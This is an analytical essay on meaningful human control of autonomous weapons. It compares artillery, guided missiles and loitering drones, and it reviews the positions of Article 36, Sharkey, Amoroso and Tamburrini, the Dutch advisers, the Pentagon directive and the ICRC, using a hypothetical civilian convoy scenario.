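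A sensor-fuzed shell flies to a place that people chose and can't be called back, like an ordinary shell, but its software determines which vehicle it hits, as an autonomous weapon's does. Scharre and Horowitz treated an air-dropped weapon of this type as an ordinary guided munition because its submunitions home in on a specific group of enemy tanks. That is fair if the tanks are parked. But suppose each submunition scans a circle 200 m across. Tanks driving at 10 m/s would cover 750 m during a 75-second flight, so the crew would have to predict where they will be, and a different column might be in the circle by then. Still, the submunition searches a small patch of ground for only seconds, so a wrong prediction could do much less harm than in a two-hour search.

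The AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile in service since 1991, raises a similar difficulty. *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a training card made with the British defence laboratory Dstl, describes the steps in its use. The pilot finds a track on the aircraft's radar, determines that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the track and calculates how to intercept it. The card concludes that a person is in the loop if "the loop" means the decision to launch, but out of it if it means the missile's guidance to the target.

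In the air-to-air attack that Scharre and Horowitz described, the pilot cannot recall or control the missile after firing. A missile used this way is like a shell in that a person chooses a particular enemy and then cannot cancel the attack. It is like an autonomous weapon in that its own sensor has to find the target again at the end, and might find another aircraft instead. The pilot's control therefore depends on predicting what will be in the radar's view, as with other missiles that lock on after launch, much as a gunner's control depends on predicting who will be at the crossroads.

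Cruise missiles come close to a controlled comparison because the United States has used the Tomahawk name and basic design for quite different weapons. Land-attack Tomahawks can strike fixed targets more than 1,000 miles away. They may fly for as long as a drone that searches for its target, but people have chosen the exact building to strike, as they would for a shell. Operators can also retarget the Block IV version in flight through a communications link, which a crew cannot do with a shell from an ordinary gun.

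In the 1980s the United States also had an anti-ship Tomahawk, which it removed from its inventory in the 1990s. Scharre and Horowitz classed it as a loitering munition. The person who launched one did not know which ship it would attack. Devitt wrote that Tomahawks and loitering munitions are both programmed to keep to a target that a person selected. This describes the land-attack Tomahawk but not the anti-ship version, which made a long flight and selected its own target.

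Some shells can also change course after firing. The Excalibur is a guided 155 mm round that lands less than 2 m from its target, according to Naval Technology. *Changing course* (2020), published by the shell's maker, Raytheon, reported that a newer variant had switched from GPS to laser guidance in tests and followed a ground operator's commands to hit a moving target. The older Copperhead shell also homed in on a laser spot, which an observer or aircraft held on the target for about the last 20 seconds. An operator who can move the spot can probably move the point of impact, but only within the area the shell can still reach, and the shell must still land somewhere.

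### How much the precedent proves

Armies accepted shells that nobody could recall at a time when nobody knew how to build any other kind. The designer of a drone can usually fit a radio link for cancelling an attack, so leaving it out is a choice that needs a reason. Armies' past use of such shells does not justify that choice, though cost, weight or the likelihood that an enemy will jam the link might.

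Some critics object to defending autonomous weapons by comparing them with existing ones. Gubrud (2015), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, complained that some advocates of autonomous weapons answer arms control proposals by pointing to weapons that already make complex lethal decisions outside human control, as if that made it too late to act. An article in E-International Relations argued that remote warfare has already set precedents for giving up meaningful human control, and that such practices gradually change which uses of force people accept as appropriate. On this view, an older weapon may show only that standards have already slipped. The objection is stronger against comparisons with automated missile defences than with shells, because gunners never had the power to recall a shell and so could not have given it up.

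Land mines are a more awkward precedent for defenders of autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood pointed out in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the usual definition of an autonomous weapon is broad enough to include land mines, missile interceptors and missiles that home in on radars, some of which have existed for decades. A mine can remain armed for years with nobody able to cancel its effect. Most states have banned mines designed to kill people, so the long use of a weapon doesn't settle whether it is acceptable.

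Lundgren and Wood want to split the broad category by adding features to the definition, such as which functions the machine performs and whether it targets people or objects. They consider it much less fraught for a machine to track a target that a person has identified than to find one by itself. They discuss ten features and leave the list open to additions, but none of the ten is how long a weapon is beyond recall. Under their current scheme, a sensor-fuzed shell and a drone that hunts tanks for two hours could get nearly the same description.

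In *Taming Killer Robots*, published by the US Air Force's Air University, Cook argued that autonomous weapons do not by their nature violate the laws of war, but that they differ fundamentally from every earlier weapon. He recommended meaningful human control as an additional standard. The artillery argument tends to conflate his two claims. The comparison with shells supports the claim about lawfulness, at least on the question of recall, but does little to refute the claim about novelty. A gunner's lack of control after firing is tolerable because the gunner knows a good deal about one place for the next minute or so. A commander might know as much about a stretch of open sea that holds only warships, even for two hours, but it is hard to see how anyone could know as much about a town with a market and a bus station for that long.

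## The view that a person must approve each attack and be able to stop it

Even if a commander cannot foresee who will be in a town's market during a two-hour search, someone could look at the market just before an attack and decide whether to go ahead. People who hold the strictest view of human control, mostly campaigners and academics, want rules requiring that a person approve each attack, knowing enough to refuse, and be able to call it off if something changes. They disagree about how far the power to stop an attack must extend, and some of their arguments support requiring approval much better than they support requiring that power.

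### Control over individual attacks

Article 36's 2013 list required information, a positive human action and accountability. Article 36 (2016) added "a potential for timely intervention" in a background paper for a CCW meeting. The paper started from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that someone who presses a fire button because a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, does not have control in any substantial sense.

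The campaign group Article 36 argued that international humanitarian law addresses people, not machines. A machine that fires at heat patterns typical of armoured vehicles is running a process whose results a commander has to anticipate, not applying the law. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty with the main rules on attacks, places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must aim at a specific military objective and judge the advantage it offers in the circumstances at the time. The group inferred from these duties that a machine may not go from one attack to the next without a fresh human judgement.

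Article 36 feared that autonomy would broaden the meaning of "an attack". A commander might send drones to destroy rocket launchers across a province for a month and call the whole month one attack. A single legal judgement on the first day would cover a strike beside a school on the thirtieth. The operation might seem proportionate overall and still include strikes that would be unlawful on their own. Article 36 thought legal reviews of new weapons would not prevent this, because the weapons could change the meaning of the terms reviewers apply.

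But Article 36 could not say where one attack ends, which makes a rule about each attack less definite. It accepted that a commander might treat a group of vehicles in a small, well-known area as one objective. Treating them this way becomes unreasonable at some point if they spread out over ground the commander knows less about, and Article 36 thought that the law alone does not fix that point.

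Article 36 argued that the longer a weapon operates, the more likely the scene or the commander's aims are to change, for instance because a ceasefire has begun, so the weapon may need "some capacity for timely intervention". This lets Article 36 object to some autonomous weapons without condemning artillery, because a shell's flight is short.

Roff and Moyes gave a fuller account in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for the same meeting. They wanted technology that is predictable and reliable, that fails safely, and that lets an operator find out what goals it is pursuing. Users need accurate information about the outcome they seek, the technology and the surroundings. A person must start the process while that information is still relevant, it must be possible to intervene in time, and particular people must answer for the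 result. Approving a campaign does not give a general control over the attacks within it.

Roff and Moyes set a loose requirement for intervention. It can come from "another system, process, or human", and "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days. A picosecond is a trillionth of a second, too short for any person to intervene. An automatic cut-off that stops a weapon at a boundary would seem to qualify, though it could catch only the problems its designers had foreseen. Roff and Moyes also wrote that people must be capable of intervening, and that it must be possible to identify them if they don't. They seem to want people to be able to intervene somewhere in the system, but not necessarily with every missile in flight.

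### Sharkey's five levels

The roboticist Noel Sharkey chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who campaign on these weapons. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, Sharkey (2018) considered how a person has to think for their approval of an attack to count. He used the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow deliberation. Automatic thinking works well for riding a bicycle, but people who rely on it suppress doubt, invent stories to fit the evidence, accept suggestions too easily and overlook missing information. A man firing a rifle may look hostile until someone checks the surroundings and sees that he is shooting at a wolf hunting his goats. Deliberation can catch the mistake, but it takes time and attention, and stress disrupts it.

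At level 1, a person deliberates about a target before starting any attack. Sharkey considered this the ideal. The person knows the situation in the target area, can react to changes since the planning stage, has time to weigh the likely harm, and can quickly suspend or abort the attack.

At level 2, software lists targets and a person chooses among them. This could be acceptable if the person deliberates about every candidate, including whether any of them is a lawful target. Sharkey was particularly wary of ranked lists, because a hurried operator tends to accept the first entry.

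At level 3, software selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack. This is what "human in the loop" usually means, and Sharkey called it unacceptable because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion and stop looking for evidence against it. He supported this with an experiment on operators supervising Tomahawk missiles. But his line between levels 2 and 3 is hard to defend. An operator with ten minutes and good video of one proposed target may deliberate better than one with ten seconds and a list of six. Time and information, which Sharkey also stressed, seem to matter more than the number of suggestions.

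Article 36 has also become more doubtful about approving targets that software proposes. Writing on its behalf in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Guyot and Moyes (2026) called on states to stop using AI-driven target recommendations until international rules exist. They wanted those rules to prevent such systems from being the primary basis for life-and-death decisions, apparently even when a person gives the final approval.

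At level 4, software selects a target and a person's only role is to veto the attack within a limited time, which puts the human on the loop. Sharkey rejected this level because nothing prompts the person to check the target properly, and because a short deadline makes automation bias worse. He also objected that the attack goes ahead unless someone intervenes, which undermines the legal presumptions that protect civilians. If the operator is still unsure when the time runs out, the person on the ground is attacked despite the doubt.

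Sharkey's example was the American Patriot air-defence system, which shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in the Iraq war, killing three airmen. The example supports only part of his argument. Patriot is built to shoot down fast missiles, so its crews would have had little time to decide under any rule. Requiring their approval would have changed what happened when they failed to decide, but it would not have given them more time.

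Sharkey rejected level 5 because the weapon's software selects the target and starts the attack without anyone's involvement.

Sharkey listed a means of rapidly suspending or aborting the attack among the necessary conditions for meaningful human control. If that means being able to stop a weapon in flight, even a careful gun crew does not meet the condition. It makes more sense if it applies to the attack as a whole, because the crew can stop before the next round, but Sharkey does not state this explicitly in his guidelines.

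### Three human roles

The Italian scholars Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini derived three human roles from the main arguments against autonomous weapons, and held that human control is meaningful only if people fill all three.

The person's first role is to act as a fail-safe, preventing the weapon's mistakes from becoming attacks on civilians or causing excessive harm. Amoroso and Tamburrini argued that machines make different mistakes from people. In tests designed to fool them, image-recognition programs have mistaken turtles for rifles. So even a weapon with a better average record than human soldiers might make a disastrous error that an attentive person would have caught. Before launch, the person needs training in the weapon's likely failures and an interface that shows why the machine proposes a target. The person must also still be able to see an error after launch and override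 the weapon.

Of the three arguments for this view, the argument from changing circumstances depends most on a power to stop, because a person who approves an attack before launch cannot take account of a bus that arrives afterwards. In *Targeting people*, a policy note for Article 36, Brehm (2019) wrote that attackers must be able to assess the expected civilian harm and to suspend or cancel an attack to prevent disproportionate harm.

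However, a later approval can sometimes serve the same purpose as a power to abort. The drone in case (a) flies for 40 seconds after selecting its target. If the operator approves the attack at the start and cannot abort it, nobody can act on anything that changes during those 40 seconds. If the operator can abort until the 23rd second, that period falls to 17 seconds. If the drone instead circled and needed approval ten seconds before impact, the period would be ten seconds, even without a power to abort, provided that the link worked that close to the target. The argument therefore supports a short interval between the last human judgement and the effect, which designers can achieve through either a late approval or a power to abort.

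The second role is to be an accountability attractor, someone a court could hold criminally responsible if an attack broke the law. International criminal law generally punishes individuals only for what they intended or knew. If a weapon unexpectedly attacks civilians, the commander can say that nobody could have foreseen it, and the programmers, the manufacturer and the officials who reviewed the weapon can each say that they played only a limited part. Amoroso and Tamburrini did not think that a state could close this gap in responsibility by paying for all the damage regardless of fault, because compensation does not replace the punishment of a war crime.

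The philosopher Susanne Burri offered a simpler answer. She argued that a conscientious commander will use an autonomous weapon only where it can reliably recognise when lethal force is permissible, and that a commander who uses it elsewhere is responsible for the harm. Amoroso and Tamburrini replied that this assumes commanders can tell which situation they are in. They often can't in a cluttered battle where several machines are reacting quickly to one another. Burri's answer is much more convincing for a weapon that attacks warships at sea where no other vessels are nearby.

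Responsibility mostly requires approval before launch. Someone who approves a particular attack with good information can answer for it, as an artillery commander does for a shell. The power to stop the attack adds a second decision for which someone can be responsible, but it can also misplace blame. A supervisor with seven seconds to notice an ambulance might be blamed for a software fault. This is one reason why responsibility requires more than a named operator. *Statement on Box V* (March 2026), by Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of more than 270 non-governmental organisations, similarly holds that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control.

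The third role is that of a moral agent. Amoroso and Tamburrini held that machines must not make decisions about the life, physical integrity or property of people in war, including enemy soldiers. The philosopher Robert Sparrow had argued that the decision to kill someone must acknowledge them as a person, and that when a machine decides, in a sense nobody decides whether they live or die. Burri compared such a machine to a hunting lion, which shows its prey no disrespect. Amoroso and Tamburrini thought this comparison reduced the decision to a check on whether the target is legitimate and left out the value of the life at stake.

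This argument from dignity requires a person to decide on the attack before it happens. A power to stop the attack adds little to that decision and can't replace it, because a supervisor may do nothing while the weapon kills. A veto alone would fail this requirement even if the supervisor had an hour to use it, so the argument goes further against level 4 than Sharkey's worry about time pressure does.

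Artillery is also a problem for this argument. A shell may kill soldiers whose presence the gun crew only inferred. Someone may have decided to attack whoever was at a crossroads, but that decision does little to acknowledge each of them as a person. Stop Killer Robots' *Regulating autonomy* (2021) made a narrower objection, to machines that use sensor data to identify people as targets, whether or not the weapon is lethal. This avoids the problem because an ordinary shell does not identify targets that way.

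### Fast missiles and different levels of control

Opponents of requiring human approval for every attack point to defences such as the American Phalanx, Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS, which shoot down incoming missiles or shells. If a ship's crew must approve every shot, a moment's hesitation can let a missile destroy the ship.

The case for a veto here rests on what happens when people do not decide in time. Suppose a gun crew fails to decide on ten alerts, of which nine are real missiles and one is an aircraft. If the gun needs the crew's approval to fire, all nine missiles get through. If it fires unless the crew vetoes the attack, it fires at all ten and wrongly hits the aircraft. Now suppose a drone over a farming district raises ten alerts, of which nine are farm trucks and one is a launcher, and again nobody decides in time. If the drone needs approval, the trucks are spared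 and the launcher escapes, perhaps only until the next day. If it attacks unless vetoed, it destroys nine trucks. Because the same failure to decide leads to very different harm, it is reasonable to want different rules for the two weapons.

Amoroso and Tamburrini built their model around such differences. They thought a blanket rule requiring human control only at the planning stage would be too permissive for a weapon that loiters, while a ban on all autonomy would outlaw missile defences that few object to. They adapted Sharkey's levels of human control slightly, so that at level 4 the supervisor can override the weapon's choices and abort the attack. Levels 1 and 2 would be the default. States could agree on exceptions according to what a weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works.

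| Use of the weapon | Lowest level of control | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Any use without an agreed exception | 2 | A person should choose the target |
| Attack on a target that people chose during planning | 3 | The operator confirms that nothing important has changed |
| Attack on people, or on objects with people inside, where there are no civilians, as on the high seas or in some deserts | 3 | Someone can check whether the enemy have surrendered or are wounded |
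| Purely defensive use against objects, such as incoming missiles | 4 | There may be no time for approval, and the weapon does not target people |

They considered level 5 incompatible with meaningful human control unless the limits on area and time are so tight that the operator effectively chooses the target. A missile fired at a specific line of tanks could meet this condition even if its software decides which tank to hit. Loitering, learning and swarming make a weapon harder to predict, which counts in favour of levels 1 and 2.

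The British Brimstone missile is a borderline case. In one mode, it searches for vehicles inside a box that an operator has drawn on the map. Amoroso and Tamburrini would not make an exception for this mode, since no person chooses the vehicle. They noted that an earlier version, which had only this mode, did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and that in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let a person select the target with a laser. A military user therefore found the autonomous mode unsuitable for at least one war, though this doesn't show that the mode was unlawful.

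The exception for missile defence also has a limit. Against the hypersonic missile in the ship example, the software would not classify the target in time to fire, and even with a much faster computer, a person would have almost no time to object. A gun that formally met the level 4 rule would then effectively be at level 5. Amoroso and Tamburrini warned that supervision of ever faster offensive weapons could become an illusion, and the same seems true of defence. Anyone who accepts these defences has to rely partly on limits that people set earlier, such as where the gun may fire and when the crew switch it on.

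Article 36 recognised in 2013 that anti-missile systems on ships already attack without a person approving each attack. It reported the argument that operators can use these systems lawfully because they understand the sensors and control where or for how long the sensors operate. It did not call for a ban on the systems, but warned that without a clear standard they could lead to weapons with less and less human control. Sharkey's guidelines, by contrast, made no exception for missile defence.

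### What the campaigns want in 2026

Stop Killer Robots wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to regulate the rest, as Anews reported after the Review Conference. Missile defences target objects, so they would presumably be regulated rather than banned, as long as people can meaningfully control them. The campaign therefore does not demand level 1 control for every weapon.

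Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), an August briefing, criticised the talks for not dealing with weapons that target people. It also warned that a growing focus on compliance with international law risked playing down the broader importance of meaningful human control. PAX's *Machines should not decide on life and death* (2025), which reproduces a statement made on the campaign's behalf, described such control as a principle for establishing what is ethically unacceptable. By that standard, a weapon could be unacceptable even if it made no legal errors.

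In March 2026, Stop Killer Robots gave another reason for the ban. It said biased systems could reproduce racism, sexism and prejudice against disabled people when choosing targets, and that developers can reduce this bias but not eliminate it. The campaign also called automation bias a threat to human control and asked states to discuss where it might arise. That concern also applies to weapons with a human in the loop.

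Human Rights Watch has changed its emphasis since 2016. That year, *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, a joint paper by Human Rights Watch and the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic, argued that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons could guarantee control over individual attacks. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts*, a statement that Bonnie Docherty delivered on 1 September 2026, Human Rights Watch instead welcomed a structure of prohibitions and regulations. It asked states to keep four components of human control in the draft: oversight by a responsible chain of command, limits on how the weapon operates, a guarantee that only a person can change its targets or mission, and the ability to deactivate or neutralise it. It also wanted a ban on systems that target people, but accepted that this could wait for treaty negotiations.

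An operator who can deactivate a weapon may still be unable to stop every attack. For example, the operator might be able to switch off a drone during a two-hour search but not during its final dive. The wording that Human Rights Watch defended seems to allow this, so its requirement for stopping an attack is weaker than Sharkey's.

Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol in a joint statement before the Review Conference, published by Human Rights Watch (2026) on 12 November. The conference instead allowed two years and left the legal status of the result open. Nicole van Rooijen, executive director of Stop Killer Robots, said postponing a binding instrument "puts civilians and humanity at risk", according to Anews. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) listed Human Rights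 Watch among the critics who accused the conference of "pushing the can down the road".

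## The view that human judgement before launch can be enough

Some governments, lawyers and military writers think a person does not have to approve each attack. In their view, people can meet their legal duties before the attack can no longer be cancelled, provided they know enough about the weapon and the place where it will search. They disagree about who should set the conditions. Dutch advisers and American officials would leave most of them to the commander. The ICRC wants a treaty that limits what a commander may launch, where and for how long.

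### The Dutch "wider loop"

In 2015 the Dutch government asked for advice on autonomous weapons from the AIV, which advises it on international affairs, and the CAVV, which advises it on public international law. Their report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets matching predefined criteria, after a person has decided to deploy it "on the understanding that an attack, once launched, cannot be stopped by human intervention".

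Because the definition uses the word "cannot", it excludes any weapon whose attack a supervisor can stop. AIV/CAVV left out the Goalkeeper, an automatic gun that protects ships from missiles, and counted only the Harpy and a few similar weapons. They said nobody can halt these weapons' attacks after activation, so activation is by definition the point of no return. Oddly, a drone would no longer count as an autonomous weapon if its makers added a working abort link, even though it would still choose its own targets.

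AIV/CAVV distinguished two loops. The narrow loop covers what happens after activation, when the weapon selects a target and attacks it. The wider loop also includes the planning, in which people set the objective, decide which types of target to attack, choose a weapon and consider the possible harm to civilians. The Harpy leaves people out of the narrow loop but not the wider one, because people set its criteria and limit where and for how long it operates. AIV/CAVV reserved the term "fully autonomous" for a weapon that leaves people out of the wider loop too, and so makes its own rules and sets its own objectives. They thought such a weapon unlikely for decades and doubted that any state would want one.

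On this view, the commander's decision to deploy the weapon is the definitive decision to use force. AIV/CAVV called activation the last moment when anyone can consider distinction, proportionality and precautions, and concluded that the delay between activation and attack calls for greater restraint. The commander must know how likely the weapon is to misinterpret its sensor data, whether false targets could meet its criteria, and in which conditions its behaviour becomes uncertain. Uncertainty matters less where there are only military targets. The commander should not deploy a weapon that does not suit the situation.

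AIV/CAVV also rejected the claim that nobody would answer for an unlawful attack. They argued that responsibility shifts to the commander who deploys the weapon, and potentially to the person who activates it. Under Dutch criminal law, a commander who knowingly accepts a substantial risk of a war crime can be liable for it. Using a weapon in a type of situation it was not developed for could meet this test. The International Criminal Court might not convict in such a case because, as AIV/CAVV acknowledged, recklessness is not enough on the prevailing reading of the court's statute. That would leave a gap for national courts to fill.

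Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) objected to this approach, which limits human control to the planning stage. In the Dutch parliament, the party GroenLinks argued that the government should insist on at least a human on the loop. The government replied that autonomous weapons are under meaningful human control if people use them responsibly, and that it rejected fully autonomous weapons.

The critics have a point, because a person can very easily count as being in the wider loop. An officer who orders a minefield also sets an objective, chooses a weapon and may think about civilians, but the mines can still kill a farmer years later. The Dutch view also makes a stricter demand, that the commander must be able to foresee what the weapon might do. Whether the commander can do so depends heavily on how long the weapon searches and how large an area it covers.

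The AIV/CAVV forecasts mostly covered the ten years to 2025. The two bodies updated their advice in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021), which noted that states were developing and using these weapons more than in 2015.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Pentagon's rules are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which dates from 2012 and had its last major update in 2023. The directive classes a weapon as autonomous, rather than semi-autonomous, if the weapon selects the target instead of an operator. Unlike the Dutch definition, this includes weapons that an operator supervises and can stop, such as an automatic gun on a ship.

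The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz (2025), who had worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, explained in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that this does not mean a human in the loop, and reported that the directive omits that phrase on purpose. The directive instead requires an informed human decision before the use of force, for which someone is accountable.

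Horowitz's first example was the Phalanx gun. A commander authorises its use to protect the ship, and an operator switches it to automatic mode when there are more incoming threats than a person can handle. Both have exercised judgement, although neither approves each shot.

Horowitz also gave the example of a future air-to-air missile for places where communications do not work. A commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the missile, which then switches on its seeker and looks for a target with image-recognition software. Nobody can override it after launch. Horowitz compared it to the AMRAAM and said that the difference is a smarter seeker. But an AMRAAM pilot can choose a particular aircraft before firing. Horowitz's missile seems to select its own target, which would be a bigger change than a better seeker.

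Horowitz accepted that some uses are harder to justify. An autonomous tank would meet so many kinds of situations and targets that it would probably need close human oversight and a narrow mission. A weapon that reliably recognises enemy ships or aircraft is easier to imagine than one that can judge whether a particular person is a combatant. The case for relying on a decision made before launch is stronger when the battlefield is "cleaner".

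Horowitz suggested that the Pentagon might abandon the loop labels for these weapons, because the labels imply continuous oversight that even existing conventional weapons lack. The United States has opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" for much the same reason. Nuclear weapons are an exception, since in 2022 the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to the president's decisions on using them.

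Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. Non-lethal weapons and those that defend bases and ships are exempt. The directive does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon or regulate research or prototypes. Senior review can stop a badly designed weapon, but it happens long before most missions, so the reviewers cannot know whether a column of refugees will use a certain road on a certain afternoon.

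The directive requires a weapon to keep to the time and area its users intended, but it sets no maximum for either. A two-day search across a province could therefore comply if the commander intended it.

The 2023 wording may not last, given the policy update that the presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered.

### Rules for the commander

In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) agreed that the human decision comes before launch but complained that the directive hardly explains what a good decision involves. The directive uses the word "appropriate" nearly two dozen times. Deveraux proposed more specific guidance on certification, authority, restrictions and accountability.

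Operators would need to be certified to use these weapons, for example through coursework and simulated missions. Policy would also specify who may order a launch. A joint task force or division might control the most controversial weapons, which would operate deep in enemy territory, while brigades or even battalions could use others. A lawful attack planned by a trained and certified staff would count as involving appropriate human judgement.

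Most restrictions would be specific to the mission. Staffs would complete a checklist that sets flight paths, the areas where the weapon may attack and how long it may operate without human contact. The Pentagon could also forbid attacks on people, or on wheeled military vehicles that look like civilian ones. After a mistaken attack, the unit would have to investigate, and the results might go into a shared database like the one for aviation accidents.

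This is a clear improvement on "appropriate", since an investigator can check whether the staff were certified and what they wrote on the checklist. But a completed checklist shows only that the staff considered the risks to civilians. They may still have accepted too much risk.

Deveraux opposed limiting the weapons to targets that are easy to recognise, such as air defences and tracked vehicles, because this would make the weapons less useful. He preferred to forbid certain actions and leave the rest to commanders. This could permit one of his scenarios, in which a weapon looking for a command post might search for tents that emit strong radio signals. An aid agency's camp could also have tents and busy radios, so the commander would need to know what else was in the area.

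American leaders have sometimes set stricter limits than the rules required. One example is the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, a small flying weapon that would have searched an area for vehicles. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense whom Deveraux quoted, said it passed its tests but never entered service because leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially in longer searches over larger areas. No rule required them to stop, so other leaders could have decided differently.

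The philosopher Nathan Wood argued in 2025 that a weapon with the human off the loop can still extend its user's will. This is plausible when the weapon hits the kind of target its user intended. A commander who wants to destroy the tanks in a valley gets what they wanted, even without knowing which tank the weapon will hit first. Wood's claim is less convincing if the weapon hits a bus. The Pentagon uses the term "unintended engagement" for force against people or objects that commanders and operators did not mean to attack. A commander may be responsible for such an attack because they took the risk, rather than because the attack carried out their will.

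### The ICRC's case for binding limits

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper, also puts the main legal judgement before launch, but draws stricter conclusions. Only people can judge whether an attack is lawful, and an autonomous weapon strikes without further human input after activation. They must therefore judge in advance every strike it could make, whatever the trigger, throughout the area and period in which the weapon is active. They must also allow for reasonably foreseeable changes.

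Each time the weapon selects and engages a target, the ICRC counts it as a separate attack that began when the weapon was activated. This addresses Article 36's worry that a commander might treat a month of strikes as one attack. A commander may still weigh the military advantage of several strikes together, but only if they are related, as when several weapons attack the radars of one air-defence system.

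The legal test is whether the user can control the weapon's effects, by directing it at military objectives and limiting the harm it causes. This doesn't require someone to control the weapon at every moment. The ICRC says that using a weapon without being able to understand, predict and explain its effects is like firing blind.

In the ICRC's view, commanders can make such a broad judgement only if strict limits reduce the number of things that could happen. It wants states to agree on these limits in a treaty:

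- The weapon may attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. A bus carrying soldiers can be a lawful target, but it may be back in civilian use by the time the weapon strikes.
- Limits on duration and area leave less time and space for the situation to change.
- A limit on the number of strikes restricts how much harm one wrong assumption can cause.
- The weapon may operate only in situations where there are no civilians or civilian objects.

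In addition to these limits, the ICRC wants effective supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time. A weapon that does not allow this should be able to destroy or neutralise itself. The ICRC therefore gives less weight to judgement before launch than AIV/CAVV or Horowitz do.

It would also ban outright weapons with unpredictable effects and weapons that target people. A sensor may not distinguish a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender from one about to raise it, and a soldier who is wounded can become protected from attack within seconds. Deveraux thought that software could learn to recognise a fighter by a weapon, a uniform and presence in enemy territory, and that progress would probably solve the problem of surrender too. But none of those three signs shows that a soldier is still fighting.

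The ICRC reports that armed forces already observe many of these limits. They typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and supervise almost all of these weapons in real time. The ICRC wants binding rules partly because militaries are starting to loosen these practices and states disagree about what existing law requires.

The history of land mines supports the case for going further than general rules. States restricted mines in 1980 and tightened the restrictions in 1996, but most decided that this was not enough to protect civilians and banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. The treaty on cluster munitions shows that states can also agree on numerical limits. It does not ban weapons that release fewer than ten submunitions if they meet certain conditions, including that each submunition is designed to engage a single object.

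The ICRC (2026) is campaigning for new rules but stressed that it does not want to ban all autonomous weapons. In August, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) accepted the group's draft as a basis for treaty negotiations but objected to two omissions. The draft did not ban weapons that target people, and it no longer limited targets to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC proposed a paragraph on each. Its ban would cover any weapon that is triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents a person.

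### A convoy at minute 20

Suppose a commander sends a drone to search a 2 km by 2 km square for 30 minutes. It may attack any armoured vehicle it finds there without further approval. After 20 minutes, a civilian convoy of 20 vehicles enters the square at 10 m/s. These numbers are illustrative.

When the drone began its search, the convoy was 12 km away by road, so a commander who checked only the square and the nearby fields would not have seen it. To rule out the arrival of any convoy at this speed during the half-hour search, the commander would need to know about traffic up to 18 km away. If the search lasted ten minutes, the distance would fall to 6 km, and the drone would have finished before the convoy arrived.

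The drone might mistake a civilian vehicle for an armoured one. If it has a 1 per cent chance of making this mistake with each vehicle, independently of the others, the chance of at least one mistake is

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 0.18$$

or about 18 per cent. In a real convoy the trucks may look alike, so the software might get them all right or all wrong. That would bring the chance of a mistake closer to 1 per cent, but the drone could then attack truck after truck. A cap of two strikes would make little difference to the first kind of mistake and a great deal to the second.

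The drone could also correctly identify a real tank and attack it while the convoy is passing. Better recognition of tanks would not prevent this. The weapon would also have to detect the civilians, and someone would have to decide in advance how it should respond to them.

AIV/CAVV would mainly consider what the commander knew at launch. The launch could be reckless if civilians used the road every afternoon or an aid agency had announced the convoy, but it could be lawful if the commander had good reason to expect an empty road, even if the drone later destroyed a truck. The American directive would probably require two senior reviews of the drone, because it is not defending a base or ship. The launch would meet the directive's rule on time and area, since the commander intended a 30-minute search of that square. Deveraux would add a certified staff and a checklist, as well as an investigation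 if the drone hit the convoy.

Sharkey would object that nobody had thought about any of the vehicles the drone might attack. GroenLinks would want a supervisor who could stop it. Horowitz mainly answers that armed forces may have to fight without reliable communications, and that someone remains accountable for the launch. That answer is strong if the alternative is losing a battle, but the commander's accountability does not make the convoy safer at minute 20.

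Judging commanders by the risks they knowingly accepted is also a problem, because those who ask few questions may know of few risks. Under the ICRC's reading of existing law, a launch would be an indiscriminate attack if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes, or if the user did not know what besides enemy military vehicles could trigger them. On this reading, the commander had to find out about the road before launching.

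The ICRC's proposed treaty would go further and probably prevent the launch. The drone's targets might be acceptable, since tanks and armoured personnel carriers are military by nature. But the commander could use the drone only where there were no civilians, which might mean closing the road or searching somewhere else. The treaty would also limit how long the drone could search, and a supervisor should be able to switch it off when the convoy appears.

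Military critics could reply that this rules out too many of the places where wars happen. AIV/CAVV observed that military targets are increasingly found in mostly civilian areas, though they took this as a reason to expect fewer uses for autonomous weapons. An enemy could also protect its tanks from the drone by keeping them near civilian traffic. The ICRC would presumably accept these drawbacks, because a commander is least able to predict what the drone will hit in such areas.

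Even if a drone were limited to attacking objects that are military by nature, it could still mistake a protected vehicle for a lawful target. For example, UN peacekeepers might escort the convoy in armoured personnel carriers. AIV/CAVV listed the vehicles of UN peace missions among specially protected objects, but a drone that recognises vehicles by shape might treat the escort as a target.

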